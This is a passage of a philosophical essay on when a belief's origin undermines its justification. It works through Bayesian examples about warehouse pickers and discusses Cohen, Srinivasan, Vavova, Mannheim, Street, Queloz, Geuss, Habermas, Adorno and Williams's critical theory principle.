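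Often, however, the arguments don't settle the matter. Rosen agrees that someone's motives for holding an idea are never enough to disprove it, but he thinks they are relevant when neither logic nor evidence gives compelling grounds for or against it. If you believe something only because it cheers you up, he writes, you should distrust the belief.

Rosen used this kind of criticism against the theory of ideology itself. He argued that people came to think of society as a self-maintaining system for reasons that were not purely rational or scientific. The idea helped make the world seem intelligible, and so more acceptable. He admits that this criticism looks odd, but replies that he isn't using the theory he rejects, because he doesn't claim that society produced the idea in order to maintain itself. A critic can thus make a case in the genetic mode without proving any functional explanation.

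It isn't obvious how far such distrust should go. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a person who learns that she believes something because it comforts her has reason to stop believing it, but not yet to believe the opposite, since comforting claims are sometimes true.

### What an origin does to the odds

We can treat the fact that someone holds a belief as evidence, like the look of the box on the assembly line. How much it should change our minds depends on how she came to hold the belief. The odds that the belief is true, once we know that someone holds it, are:

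odds before × Pr(she holds it | it is true) ÷ Pr(she holds it | it is false)

Suppose pay follows output in 100 of 200 warehouses, so the odds that it does in any given warehouse are 1:1 before we ask anyone. We then ask one picker in each warehouse whether she believes that pay follows output there.

If the firm shows the same persuasive training film everywhere, pickers are equally likely to believe the claim wherever they work. Suppose 90 of the 100 pickers believe it where it is true, and 90 of the 100 believe it where it is false. Half of the 180 believers are right, so learning that a picker believes the claim gives us no evidence that it is true, and the probability stays at 0.5.

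Pickers might instead compare their pay slips with the number of crates they pack. They sometimes make mistakes, so 90 believe the claim where it is true and 30 believe it where it is false. The probability that a believer is right then rises to 90/120, or 0.75.

Finally, managers might show the film mainly in warehouses where pay doesn't match output, because pickers complain there. Then perhaps 30 pickers believe the claim where it is true and 90 where it is false. Only 30 of the 120 believers are right, so the probability falls to 0.25.

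Suppose an auditor then examines the payroll and reports that pay follows output. That report is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by nine.

| How pickers come to believe the claim | Chance of belief if true | Chance of belief if false | Probability that the claim is true | Probability after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
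| The firm shows the film everywhere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Pickers compare pay slips with crates | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| The firm shows the film where pay is out of line | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

These calculations assume that the film does not influence the auditor. If he only asked the pickers what they thought, his report would add nothing.

If the firm shows the film everywhere, it would be a fallacy to conclude that pay probably doesn't follow output. But someone who had put the probability that it does at 0.75, because he thought the pickers had checked their pay slips, should go back to 0.5 when he learns about the film. If managers show the film where pay doesn't follow output, he can reasonably conclude that the claim is probably false, until the auditor's report makes it probable again. Origins can therefore be evidence for or against a belief, or no evidence at all,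 and other evidence can outweigh them. The fallacy is to draw a stronger conclusion from a belief's origin than the two chances justify.

A critic can't learn those chances from a bad motive. If she proves that the firm made the film to keep wages down, she has shown that it had a reason to show the film whether or not the claim was true. That suggests that the first row of the table applies. To show that the third row applies, she would need to find out where the managers showed the film.

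It also matters how probable the belief was before we heard anyone's testimony. Boudry gives the example of Ouija boards, on which a glass seems to spell out messages from the dead. Psychologists have found that the people touching the glass move it without realizing. Boudry thinks it would be absurd to deny that this makes their belief in ghosts less likely to be true. He is right, but only because the moving glass was their evidence. Without it, we should return to the probability we gave to ghosts before the séance, which for most of us was very low. The same is true of a friend who thinks the CIA is tapping his phone and turns out to suffer from delusions of persecution. We stop taking his suspicion seriously because the CIA taps very few people's phones. The claim that pay follows output isn't so improbable to begin with, so a critic who discredits the training film can't expect the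 same result.

The calculation is harder to do for the evaluative part of the wages belief. We could count the warehouses where pay follows output, but to count those where people deserve their pay, we would first have to agree on what people deserve, which is what the critic and the picker disagree about.

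## Which origins take away a belief's justification

In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), G. A. Cohen recalls choosing to study philosophy at Oxford rather than Harvard. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements that are true because of how the world is, such as "some bachelors own dogs". At Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, most students learned to reject it, and Cohen thought that he would have rejected it too if he had gone there. This disturbed him because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think that the distinction is sound.

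Having a cause can't by itself discredit Cohen's belief, since every belief has causes. Some causes are also good reasons. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. Other causes don't discredit a belief even though they aren't reasons for it. Amia Srinivasan (2015) notes in *The Archimedean Urge* that she would not believe that Paris is the capital of France if she had never existed. If facts like that took away justification, nobody would know anything, including where anyone's beliefs came from.

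A debunking argument concludes that a belief isn't justified because of what caused it. It needs a condition that separates the origins that defeat a belief from those that don't. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* calls the problem of finding this condition the "Genealogical Defeat Question" and illustrates it with an example in which you seem to remember eating a durian for breakfast. If a friend tells you that she watched you eat it, you have learned what caused your memory, and you can go on believing it. If she tells you instead that she watched you take a drug that gives people vivid false memories of eating unusual fruit, you have a reason to stop trusting your memory, which is called an undercutting defeater. A good condition should give the right answer in both cases and explain why they differ.

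### Believing it whether or not it is true

Perhaps the drug defeats your belief because you would seem to remember the durian whether or not you had eaten one. Philosophers call a belief insensitive if the person would still hold it, using the same method, even if it were false. An order picker's belief that pay follows output is also insensitive if she holds it because of a film that her firm shows everywhere.

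But some insensitive beliefs seem justified. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He would believe this even if the bag had caught on the way down. Yet bags almost never catch in the chute, and most of us would say he knows that the bag will soon be in the basement.

A general ban on insensitive beliefs also leads to scepticism. If a scientist were keeping your brain alive in a vat and feeding it your current experiences, you would still believe that you weren't a brain in a vat, so that belief is insensitive. If the ban means you don't know that you aren't a handless brain in a vat, it seems to follow that you don't know that you have hands.

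Robert Nozick, who developed the sensitivity condition, avoided this result by denying that we always know what follows from the things we know. In the seminar handout *Genealogy of Belief*, Srinivasan (2015) explains why this denial is awkward for someone who wants to debunk moral beliefs. If we would think slavery bad whatever the moral truth was, our belief that slavery is bad is insensitive. But we also believe that Pharaoh's treatment of the Hebrews was bad because slavery is bad, and this belief may be sensitive, since we would not hold it if he had never enslaved them. If it is, we would know that his treatment of them was bad because slavery is bad, without knowing that slavery is bad.

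### Being right by luck

Sosa proposed a less demanding condition, safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief using a sufficiently similar method. The belief of the man with the rubbish is safe because chutes rarely jam. People's belief that they have hands is also safe, as long as they could not easily have been brains in vats.

The condition needs a change to apply to mathematics or philosophy. Srinivasan imagines someone bad at arithmetic who guesses that 236 plus 582 is 818. Her belief could not have been false, because the sum could not have been anything else, but she could easily have guessed 808. For beliefs of this kind, Srinivasan asks whether the person could easily have believed the opposite by a similar method.

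Cohen could easily have gone to Harvard, but he fails this test only if he would have used a similar method there. He would have if we describe his method as believing what his teachers taught him, but he might not have if we describe it as assessing arguments with the skills that Oxford gave him. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Almost any method could easily lead to error if we describe it very broadly, and hardly any could if we describe it narrowly enough. Srinivasan thinks there is no neutral way to choose a description, because each side will describe the method to suit its view of whether the person knows.

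Some beliefs may also be safe without being justified. Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2025), in *Political Genealogies for Conspiracy Theories, Debunked*, discusses Nader Shoaibi's example of a man who grows up among people who revere a neo-Nazi leader. He believes the leader's conspiracy theories because he trusts the people around him, which is usually a reliable way to form beliefs. He could not easily have come to think otherwise, so Shoaibi counts his beliefs as safe. They can count as safe only under the version of the safety condition adapted for arithmetic, because under Sosa's version a false belief cannot be safe.

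True beliefs raise the same problem for both versions. Suppose the law requires employers to pay by output, and nobody is likely to repeal it. A firm shows its pickers a film explaining that pay depends on output, but would have shown the same film under any other law. The pickers' belief is true, and they could not easily have been wrong. Yet a picker who learns how the firm chose the film loses the only reason she had for the belief.

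Stamatiadis-Bréhier suggests that one could require beliefs to be sensitive as well as safe. This would discredit the belief in the film case, but it would also bring back the problem of brains in vats. Alternatively, one could describe the neo-Nazi's method more precisely and ask whether he trusts experts with a good track record. This is sensible, but the critic then has to defend her description of the method. Stamatiadis-Bréhier prefers to ask whether the facts explain the belief.

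### Facts that explain the belief

Your breakfast explains your memory if you ate the durian, but not if you took the drug. Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke turned this difference into a condition. A person should suspend a belief if she thinks that no facts in the domain it is about explain it, and that it explains none of those facts. They added the second part because some beliefs make themselves true, as the depositors' belief did in Merton's bank. Under this condition, the film shown everywhere defeats the pickers' belief even if a law guarantees that the belief is true, because the facts about pay don't help explain why the pickers hold it.

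*Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* finds several faults in this condition. A belief about your breakfast is about you as well as durians, and the fact that you took the drug is also a fact about you. The drug therefore doesn't defeat the belief if a connection with either subject is enough, but requiring a connection with everything the belief is about makes the condition very strict. On either reading, the condition gives strange results for beliefs about things that don't exist. Some philosophers hold that "there are no orcs" is true although the world doesn't contain a separate fact of there being no orcs. They would have to accept that no such fact explains their belief, and then give the belief up.

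Beliefs about the future are another difficulty, because tomorrow's sunrise can't explain why we expect it today. One could answer that the earth's rotation explains both tomorrow's sunrise and the past sunrises from which we predict it. On this answer, a belief and a fact may be suitably connected because they share an explanation.

The paper proposes that a belief loses its justification when the person thinks it has no explanatory connection with whatever makes it true. "Pay follows output or orcs exist" needs only the fact about pay to make it true, and "there are no orcs" may not need anything. This version also handles a case that the original condition misses. If managers show their film only in warehouses where pay doesn't match output, facts about pay explain why the pickers there think it matches, but those facts make the belief false.

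Korman and Locke have since replaced their condition. They now ask whether a person is entitled to think that the facts that explain her belief also support it, given everything else she ought to believe. This comes close to how we ordinarily judge such cases. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* objects that one of the other things she ought to believe may be that she has acquired a defeater, and the condition was supposed to decide whether she has.

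### Independent reason to expect a mistake

People often can't tell whether their beliefs are safe or what explains them, but they still have to decide what to think. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Katia Vavova (2016) considers people who hear that they believe something only because they are liberals, Christians, Americans or women. She thinks such an influence is only sometimes evidence of error. On her principle, you should become less confident to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't depend on the disputed belief or on the reasoning that led you to it.

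The principle would rule out far more beliefs if it required independent reason to think that you are right. Nobody can show that her eyesight is reliable without using her senses at some point, so we would have to give up every belief based on sight. Under Vavova's principle, you can keep a belief until something counts against it. The news about the drug counts against your memory of the durian, but White's memory of the name Owen is no reason to expect a mistake about the baby.

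Cohen does have some independent reason to expect a mistake. Suppose that 90 of 100 philosophers trained at Oxford accept the distinction and 90 of 100 trained at Harvard reject it. Whichever view is correct, exactly 100 of the 200 are right. If Cohen sets aside the arguments about the distinction itself, and has no other reason to think Oxford-trained philosophers are better judges, he should give himself an even chance of being right.

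Part of his problem is that able people disagree, and he would face that even if they had all studied in one place. The belief's origin also weakens the reassurance he might have taken from the agreement of nearly everyone he respected in Oxford. If they agree because they had the same teachers, their agreement doesn't count as 90 independent judgments.

A person can also be lucky in when and where they were educated. Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* gives the example of William Paley, the theologian who argued that living things must have had a designer. He died in 1805, four years before Darwin was born. We reject his conclusion partly because we were born later. That doesn't trouble us, because we have evidence he never saw and can expect it would have changed his mind. Cohen couldn't say the same of people at Harvard, who could read the same papers he did.

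Vavova's principle may be too strict for moral disputes. In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan imagines that you have known your friend Robert for years and think his judgment is as good as yours. You then discover that he thinks homosexuality is immoral, and neither of you can persuade the other. If you set aside your own view of homosexuality, you seem to have as much reason to trust Robert as to trust yourself. Srinivasan thinks you should still keep your view and conclude that something, perhaps a bigoted home, has impaired his judgment on this subject, even though your only reason to think so is that homosexuality isn't immoral.

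One could reply that what you know about prejudice gives you independent evidence against Robert, for example how often people have predicted social ruin from tolerance and been wrong. But the verdict depends on how much you have to set aside. If you have to set aside only your opinion about homosexuality, you still have a good deal to go on, but if you have to set aside everything you believe about morality, you have almost nothing to judge either of you by.

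### Why debunking may achieve less than it seems to

Srinivasan doubts that any such condition will give critics what they want, and says that White reached a similar conclusion. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, she imagines a critic who tells her that she is a feminist only because of leftist indoctrination, and that with another education she would have believed the opposite. She answers that she doesn't simply believe what she was taught but reflects on women's experience with the help of feminist theory, and that people with patriarchal beliefs use a different and worse method. The critic objects that she can call her method better only if she assumes that feminism is right, which is the point in dispute. But he relies on a disputed assumption too, because he can treat the two methods as the same only if he assumes that her reflection doesn't lead to the truth.

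The critic may also undermine his own premises. Suppose he argues that philosophical beliefs are unjustified because they depend on where people studied, and supports this with the claim that knowledge has to be safe. As Srinivasan points out, a philosopher is much more likely to accept that claim if she trained at Oxford recently. The critic therefore isn't justified in believing it by his own standard.

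Some debunkers answer that their premises come from good scientific practice, not philosophical intuition. Srinivasan agrees that science supports a general concern with reliability. But nobody has tested a principle as specific as the one debunkers need, that we should give up any belief when we have strong, undefeated evidence that it is unsafe. She infers that debunkers can't give anyone a reason to accept their conclusion, not that the conclusion is false.

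Srinivasan's defence of our beliefs rests on externalism, the view that whether a person is justified can depend on facts outside her mind that she may be unable to detect. On this view, you and a brain in a vat may have exactly the same experiences, but you know that you have hands and it doesn't, because you are lucky in your circumstances. Srinivasan thinks a person can have "genealogical luck" in the same way, if her upbringing happened to give her a good way of forming moral beliefs.

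Externalists can also dispute what counts as evidence. Suppose Mary tells the truth exactly half the time, and she tells Srinivasan that Liz is in Hawaii. On Mary's word alone, the chance that Liz is there is 50 percent, but Srinivasan has just seen Liz in Oxford. Similarly, a person's upbringing might give her no evidence about whether slavery is wrong. But if she knows that it is wrong, then on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's externalist view, that knowledge is part of her evidence. The critic will say that her only evidence is that slavery seems wrong to her. Srinivasan replies that a general sceptic restricts our evidence in the same way when he allows us only the evidence that we seem to have hands.

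This reply shows that a belief can survive the discovery that it depended on luck, but it is less useful to someone who wants to find out whether she has been lucky. A man with a racist upbringing can also say that his education taught him to see what others miss, and he may not be able to tell that he is wrong. Srinivasan admits that people can take comfort in the reply only if they still have confidence in their beliefs, because someone who has begun to doubt a belief can't use that belief to prove that she was lucky to acquire it.

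She also notes that people have claimed this sort of luck to justify dominating others. She thinks it matters who makes the claim, and that a worker who sees exploitation where his employer sees free exchange may well owe the insight to his position. That may be so, but his position doesn't prove that he is right. To prove that, he would have to show his employer something the employer had overlooked.

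The charge of self-defeat applies to arguments against whole areas of thought. It doesn't protect the belief about wages from a critic who says the firm would have shown the same film whatever the facts about pay. She relies on a general point about evidence, which she didn't learn from the film.

### Mannheim's paradox

Theorists of ideology faced the problem of self-defeat long before the recent debate. When Karl Mannheim extended the suspicion of ideology to every group, he had to include people who study ideology. If social origins discredit thoughts, they discredit the critic's thoughts too, including her thought that social origins are discrediting. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz later named this "Mannheim's paradox".

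Mannheim answered that a view's social origin limits how much the view covers but doesn't make it false. He compared political thinking to looking at an object, which people can only do from some place. Two people who see it differently can each work out why it looks different to the other. He called this position "relationism" to distinguish it from the relativist idea that any view is as good as any other. He also hoped that intellectuals could combine the partial views of different groups, because they came from several classes and shared an education that loosened their ties to any one class. For instance, a landlord may notice that controlled rents discourage repairs, and a tenant that they let families stay near their work. Somebody without a stake in either position could take account of both.

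Intellectuals have stakes of their own, though. They live on salaries and grants and have reason to overestimate the importance of education. Combining views doesn't guarantee an improvement either. If the landlord and the tenant are both mistaken about why rents are high, a view that combines their beliefs will contain both mistakes.

A better answer is to deny that social origin discredits thought in general. If the critic claims only that some origins take away a belief's justification, the paradox disappears, because her theory no longer implies that her own beliefs are discredited, though they may still fail the same test. Suppose she thinks that the firm misleads its pickers about pay. If she took this from a lecturer who would have said it about any firm, the lecture gives her no reason to believe it about this one. If she found it out by comparing the payroll with the output records,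 those records explain her conclusion, even though her politics may explain why she looked.

### When there may be no independent truth

We can say that a belief's origin failed to track the truth only if we assume there is a truth to track. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a truth about what people deserve to be paid.

In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street published a well-known debunking argument against moral realism, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. Evolution has deeply influenced what people value, for example by favouring those who cared for their children. Street argues that realists must say either that evolution shaped our values without regard to moral truths, or that our ancestors survived because they could detect those truths. In the first case, she argues, our values are probably wrong, unless evolution pushed them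 in the right direction by an enormous coincidence. She thinks science doesn't support the second.

Street gives up realism rather than conclude that we know nothing about what is valuable. She holds that what is valuable depends on our attitudes. In her handout, Srinivasan distinguishes such anti-realist arguments from sceptical ones, which conclude that our beliefs are unjustified.

A realist can try to explain the match between our values and the truth without saying that one caused the other. Srinivasan compares this to rainfall in the Amazon basin and a Dutch commodity market that rise and fall together because they share an underlying mathematical structure. Similarly, the moral truths might be mainly about social harmony, and evolution might have favoured creatures whose moral beliefs promoted harmony. This would explain the match only to someone who already accepts that harmony matters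 morally, and a debunker could ask where that belief came from.

If Street is right and values depend on attitudes, a critic can no longer object that a value's origin failed to track an independent truth, but can still criticize the value in other ways. An order picker may think that pay should follow output because she believes that output shows how hard people work. That belief about effort is factual, and if she got it from the training film, the critic can undercut it. The value may also conflict with things she cares about more, such as keeping on older colleagues who have slowed down. Even anti-realists usually allow that people can be wrong about what follows from their own attitudes. But if the picker has her facts right and her values are consistent, the critic has no further objection based on tracking the truth.

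### Asking what an idea does

Srinivasan proposes that an idea's history can matter for reasons unrelated to justification. It can show what the idea does, whose power it supports, and what people might do with it instead. She finds this approach in Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), which traces modern moral values to the resentment of slaves against their masters. On her reading, Nietzsche objected that moral beliefs held back exceptional people, and he cared little whether the beliefs were true. He wanted to show that the slaves had held these people back by renaming weakness "goodness" and submission "obedience".

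The historian Samuel Moyn offers a more recent example. He traces the prominence of human rights to the 1970s, and suggests that talk of human rights helped legitimate Western intervention and, by concentrating on whether people have enough, left room for enormous growth in inequality. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that one might as well blame justice or love for not having done enough to transform the world. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is explaining why powerful people found the language useful, not blaming human rights, and that he wants us to stop treating human rights as the whole of global justice. His account gives us a reason to add other demands, but it doesn't affect whether torture violates a human right.

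Srinivasan calls it "worldmaking" when people change the world by changing how they represent it. For example, people used to think that a husband could not rape his wife, and feminists campaigned to make marital rape conceivable as a crime. A history that shows who established the old way of speaking, and how, can help people replace it. But people with any aims can engage in worldmaking, and Srinivasan suspects that the most successful worldmakers of recent years may be on the right. Like other critics in the functional mode, a critic who engages in worldmaking needs a view about which changes would be good. Srinivasan acknowledges the difficulty in the case of Catharine MacKinnon, who holds that male power has shaped even our standards of objectivity. MacKinnon embraces the difficulty and doesn't try to explain how her own criticism is possible.

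### Rejecting a concept whose claims are true

Matthieu Queloz (2023), in *Debunking Concepts*, argues that a concept's history can discredit the concept without discrediting any belief that contains it. Philosophers have usually assumed that a history that discredits one also discredits the other. Richard Joyce imagines someone who discovers that he has the concept of Napoleon only because somebody slipped him a pill that produces beliefs about Napoleon. He should then suspend every belief that implies Napoleon existed. But this example works by casting doubt on a claim about what exists, and many objectionable concepts don't involve a false claim of that kind.

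Queloz suggests asking who would need a concept, given what they care about, what they can do, and the circumstances they live in. Some social scientists think the concept of honour developed among people who owned cattle, which are easy to steal, and had no effective state to protect them. A man known to risk his life over a single cow will lose fewer to thieves. Someone who keeps his money in a bank and can call the police doesn't have this reason to think in terms of honour, though he may have others. Learning how the concept originated doesn't show him that any judgment about who acted honourably was false.

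People may also object to a concept's purpose. In Queloz's example, a young woman begins to suspect that the concept of chastity doesn't come from divine commands and mainly serves men who want to restrain women's sexual behaviour. She can still apply the concept, and she accepts that claims about who is chaste are often true and well supported, but she stops using it to decide how to live.

Giving up a factual belief to help the union would be wishful thinking, but a picker can reject a concept without denying any facts. Suppose her firm records the minutes when she isn't scanning parcels as "idle time", a measure its managers introduced to decide whom to dismiss. The record accurately shows 14 minutes for Tuesday, 9 of which she spent helping a new colleague and 5 walking to the toilet. She can accept the figure and still refuse to judge her day by it.

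She might have found out whom the measure serves by watching how managers use it now. Queloz grants that there may be other ways to reach such insights, but he thinks history helps to pick out a concept's important effects from the countless others. History can also mislead, because people put old concepts to new uses. If the union used the same records to prove that the toilets were too far away, the measure would serve the pickers too, whatever the managers had intended.

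Queloz accepts that a history which discredits a concept for one person may vindicate it for another. A manager who wants to ship more parcels has good reason to keep counting idle minutes. The picker's verdict depends on what she cares about, which also has a history. If ten years in the warehouse have taught her to admire speed above everything else, she may feel ashamed of the 14 minutes.

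## Whether people would keep a belief after learning how they got it

The picker who has learned to admire speed is ashamed of her 14 idle minutes, and the firm's records can't settle whether she should be. In critical theory, the Frankfurt School's name for its kind of social criticism, that is for her to judge. The test is whether she would still admire speed if she knew how her work at the warehouse had led her to and what her admiration does for the firm, and if nobody could punish her for her answer.

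A form of consciousness fails the free acceptance test, and so counts as false, if the people who hold it would give it up once they knew its origin and effects and could judge without coercion. The test combines the three modes of criticism. A critic needs the genetic mode to find out where a belief came from and the functional mode to find out what it does. If people would drop the belief after learning these things, they hold it only through ignorance, which is the kind of fault a critic looks for in the epistemic mode. Geuss had already used parts of the test when he asked whether people would keep a belief after learning its effects, or after admitting a motive they had been unable to acknowledge.

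*Critical theory in the Frankfurt School*, a post on the blog *Understanding Society*, quotes Geuss's definition of a critical theory as one that gives people knowledge "inherently productive of enlightenment and emancipation". They learn that something has been coercing them without their noticing, and this is supposed to free them from it and let them work out what their true interests are.

### Real interests

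Talk of "true" or "real" interests may suggest that the critic already knows what people ought to want, but Geuss starts from needs, which are less controversial. *On Needs and Interests* (2006), a set of notes on his book, summarizes a need as whatever a person or a society can't function successfully without. People have an interest in meeting their needs whether or not they know about them. Their interests also depend on how their desires could fit together in a good life. In one of Geuss's examples, someone wants to spend all his waking hours drinking gin. He isn't mistaken about what he wants, but satisfying this desire would leave him unable to satisfy most of his others.

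Geuss describes two ways to define a person's real interests. On the "perfect-knowledge" approach, they are the interests he would have if he knew everything. On the "optimal-conditions" approach, they are the interests he would discover if he were not deprived or coerced and had at least a minimum of correct information. The two approaches can give different results. A man who grew up hungry may fill his cellar with tinned food even though he knows the shops will not run out. More knowledge wouldn't stop him from wanting the tins, but he might never have wanted them if he had always had enough to eat. However, it isn't obvious that the interests he would have had after a different childhood are his real interests.

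The historian Quentin Skinner, reviewing Geuss's book in *The New York Review of Books*, raises a possibility that Geuss leaves out. Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, think that a person can have a good reason to do something even if he still has no desire to do it after the fullest reflection. If they are right, people could pass the free acceptance test and still be wrong about what they should value. Skinner thinks Habermas seems to have hesitated over this, sometimes suggesting that reason alone could motivate us and elsewhere requiring our real interests to coincide at some point with our considered desires. The free acceptance test needs the second view because it lets the people who hold a belief judge it.

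### Beliefs people would reject on reflection

Habermas calls the conditions in which people could judge freely the "ideal speech situation". Everyone affected by an institution takes part in an unlimited debate about it, and only the better argument sways them. Skinner compares this to the state of nature in Locke and Rousseau, because in both cases we ask whether free and equal people could have agreed to the institutions we have. Max Horkheimer, who led the Frankfurt School before the war, had a similar aim. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Critical Theory* quotes his hope that all the social conditions people can control would come to depend on "real consensus".

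As Skinner reconstructs his argument, Habermas holds that free debate is the only rational way to acquire a belief that legitimizes power. We acquired ours under constraint, because we never freely debated whether to accept our political or economic system. If we realized this, we would find our beliefs "reflectively unacceptable". In his view, our consciousness is false both because we are wrong about how we acquired these beliefs and because we therefore think they are suitable to hold.

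As it stands, this argument would discredit too many beliefs. Children don't freely debate the multiplication table either, and they don't give it up later when they realize that a teacher made them learn it. Also, probably few people ever thought they had chosen their economic system in a debate, so this mistake can't be what keeps them attached to it. The argument works better if we ask what people *would* accept in a free debate, however they first formed the belief. Many beliefs that people acquired under pressure would pass this test.

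Habermas expected people to free themselves in stages, as a patient does in psychoanalysis. They would become aware of what had unconsciously shaped their beliefs, then understand their society correctly, and this understanding would free them. He expected this because he thought relationships of power keep their hold only while people fail to see through them. Rosen's hostages, who see through the gunman and still can't move, show that understanding may not free people. The test can show whether people accept a power because of a delusion, but they may still have to live under that power after losing the delusion.

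Habermas also claimed that the process gives people a special kind of knowledge, since he thought the alternative was to treat their decisions as arbitrary. Geuss replied that a hungry person's decision to eat isn't arbitrary, but that doesn't make eating a form of knowledge.

The test also changes what it takes to confirm a theory. Unlike an astronomer, a critical theorist makes a claim about what certain people would think after hearing her explanation, so she needs their free assent to confirm it. If they understand the explanation, have nothing to fear, and still keep the belief, this counts against her theory. But their assent isn't enough, because they might accept a false explanation. If she tells the pickers that the firm made their training film to keep wages down, they may believe her and drop what the film taught them, even if a charity made it for some other purpose. She also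 needs ordinary evidence that her history is right.

### Habermas and Adorno on standards

People decide which beliefs to keep by their own standards of what makes a belief acceptable. In some communities, people might think the best reason to believe something is that the elders taught it. If they learned that their respect for the elders came from the elders' teaching, they would be reassured. A critic who wants to call their belief a delusion has to say that they ought to judge it by a different standard.

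Habermas claims that everyone who speaks is already committed to the standard of free discussion. If the villagers ever assert things and give reasons, they implicitly accept that a claim should be able to survive questions from anyone, including questions about the elders. Habermas (1998) accepts that the God's-eye view has lost its authority and that we can't explain the validity of moral norms by saying that they describe moral facts, so for him the universal standard has to come from what people do when they argue with one another.

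Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, agreed that all speakers are in some sense committed to the idea of truth, but denied that Habermas's conclusion follows. It would follow only if "true" meant "what people would agree on in an ideal discussion", and Williams saw no reason to accept that. Habermas also has to assume that if communication is possible only when people in general follow a rule, each person always has a reason to follow it. But a liar depends on others' honesty and may still have good reason to lie. The elders could answer questions about the harvest sincerely and forbid questions about themselves without making communication in the village impossible.

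Geuss makes a related criticism in *Presuppositions* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2019), where he writes that philosophers look for such conditions because they can't bear the thought that what we can know is limited and changes, and that we have nothing beyond it. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib had defended Habermas by saying that he only analyses what we presuppose as speakers. Geuss didn't think this answered his criticism, and asked whether she meant that we share these presuppositions as we share the rules of chess, which bind only people who are playing.

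As Geuss presents him, Adorno made a more modest claim. The critic starts from the standards that a group holds at a particular time and from what frustrates its members in trying to live by them, without claiming that the same criticism would be valid for everyone. If a firm's managers and pickers all say that equal work deserves equal pay, but women there earn less than men for packing the same crates, the critic can object by appealing to the standard they already share, without a theory of language.

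Adorno didn't think the critic could take the group's standards as she finds them. Ng quotes a passage in which he refuses to choose between questioning a whole culture from outside and confronting it with its own norms. He agreed with Hegel that a method that keeps strictly to the limits of its object already goes beyond them. Someone who takes equal pay for equal work seriously will soon have to ask what counts as equal work, and may find the firm's own answer inadequate. This requires something in people's present experience that points beyond their society as it is. Ng lists several theorists' proposals, including labour for Marx, modernist art for Adorno and social recognition for the contemporary philosopher Axel Honneth. These are very different, and a critic who picks one will have to explain why the people she addresses should care about it.

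The disagreement matters most for the village. Habermas can say the villagers' belief is a delusion even if they would keep it after hearing everything, because they judge it by the wrong standard. But he then has to defend a standard they don't accept. On Adorno's view, the critic can only look for conflicts within what the villagers already think, for instance if the elders have taught contradictory things or have punished people for doubts that turned out to be right. If she finds none, she has no criticism to make on their terms. Kögler (2020), in *Interests Interpretation and Dialogue*, raises this worry about Morris, who also thinks ideology critique needs no special foundation for its standards. Kögler questions whether a critique so closely tied to its own situation keeps the critical potential of ideology critique and its claim to knowledge.

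### Williams's critical theory principle

Williams kept the test but gave up the universal theory behind it, by narrowing the question from beliefs in general to people's acceptance of power over them. His posthumous collection of political essays, *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), sets out the critical theory principle. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification of power does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

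The first premise is that the ability to coerce people can't by itself justify coercing them. The second is that if a state coerces people and also tells them that they would be wrong to fight back, it claims authority over them and, Williams holds, owes each of them a justification. He calls this the "basic legitimation demand". The Spartans claimed no such authority over the Helots, whom they had enslaved. They openly regarded the Helots as enemies, and for a time Spartan officials declared war on them every time they took office. Williams thinks that Helot slavery surely violated rights, but he describes it as warfare within a territory, not as government.

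The principle follows if we add that a ruler often offers his subjects' acceptance as the justification for his power, or as proof that they have received one. If his coercive power produced that acceptance, then by citing it he is only appealing to his power again, which the first premise rules out. We don't have to know whether his subjects' beliefs are false. We also don't have to wait for them to complain, since Williams observes that people can be drilled into accepting the power that drills them.

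Williams had discussed the principle at greater length in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). There he considers the objection that it commits the genetic fallacy and concedes a good deal to it. The fact that somebody caused a belief, even by using power, doesn't discredit it. Children often attend school because they have to, and a good teacher gets them to listen by what Williams calls a benign form of seduction. He therefore asks whether a group would abandon a belief if its members properly understood where it had come from. People would keep most of what they learned at school even if they understood how they had come to believe it.

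He then imagines people at the bottom of a hierarchy reflecting on why they think it just. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. We believe that the distribution of power here is basically just.
2. We believe it only because members of the more powerful party, our instructors, trained us to.
3. The instructors have the authority to teach us this only if the system is just, because the system gave them their authority.
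4. We can explain why they believe in their own authority, and so why they teach us this, without supposing that it is true.

The last step of this reasoning fails for arithmetic. People would probably not bother to teach the multiplication table unless it was at least likely to be true, and they also show pupils how to check it with a pile of beans. The instructors in the hierarchy, by contrast, have an interest in being believed, and they and their pupils may have no independent way to find out whether the system is just.

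Williams says that these people have reason to reject the claim that the system is just, and not merely to conclude that they don't know whether it is. This is more than one would expect, since the film shown in every warehouse left the question about pay exactly as open as before. His answer depends on the subject being power. When a factual belief loses its support, nothing follows about the fact. But the instructors' party is still better off and still giving orders, and those orders need a justification. Without the only one on offer, they are coercion. A defender of the hierarchy could still look for another justification. Williams's formula allows for this, since under it the distribution is unjust only as far as this consideration goes.

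He also explains why a false justification is not enough to make a system unjust. Everyone in a religious hierarchy, including those at the top, may believe an untrue story about the gods. We might then say that they all share a mistaken picture of the world and that nobody is treating anyone else unjustly. But the system is unjust if those at the bottom accept the story only because of the power of those at the top, and the injustice then comes from how they acquired the belief rather than from its being false.

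### How much the power must have contributed

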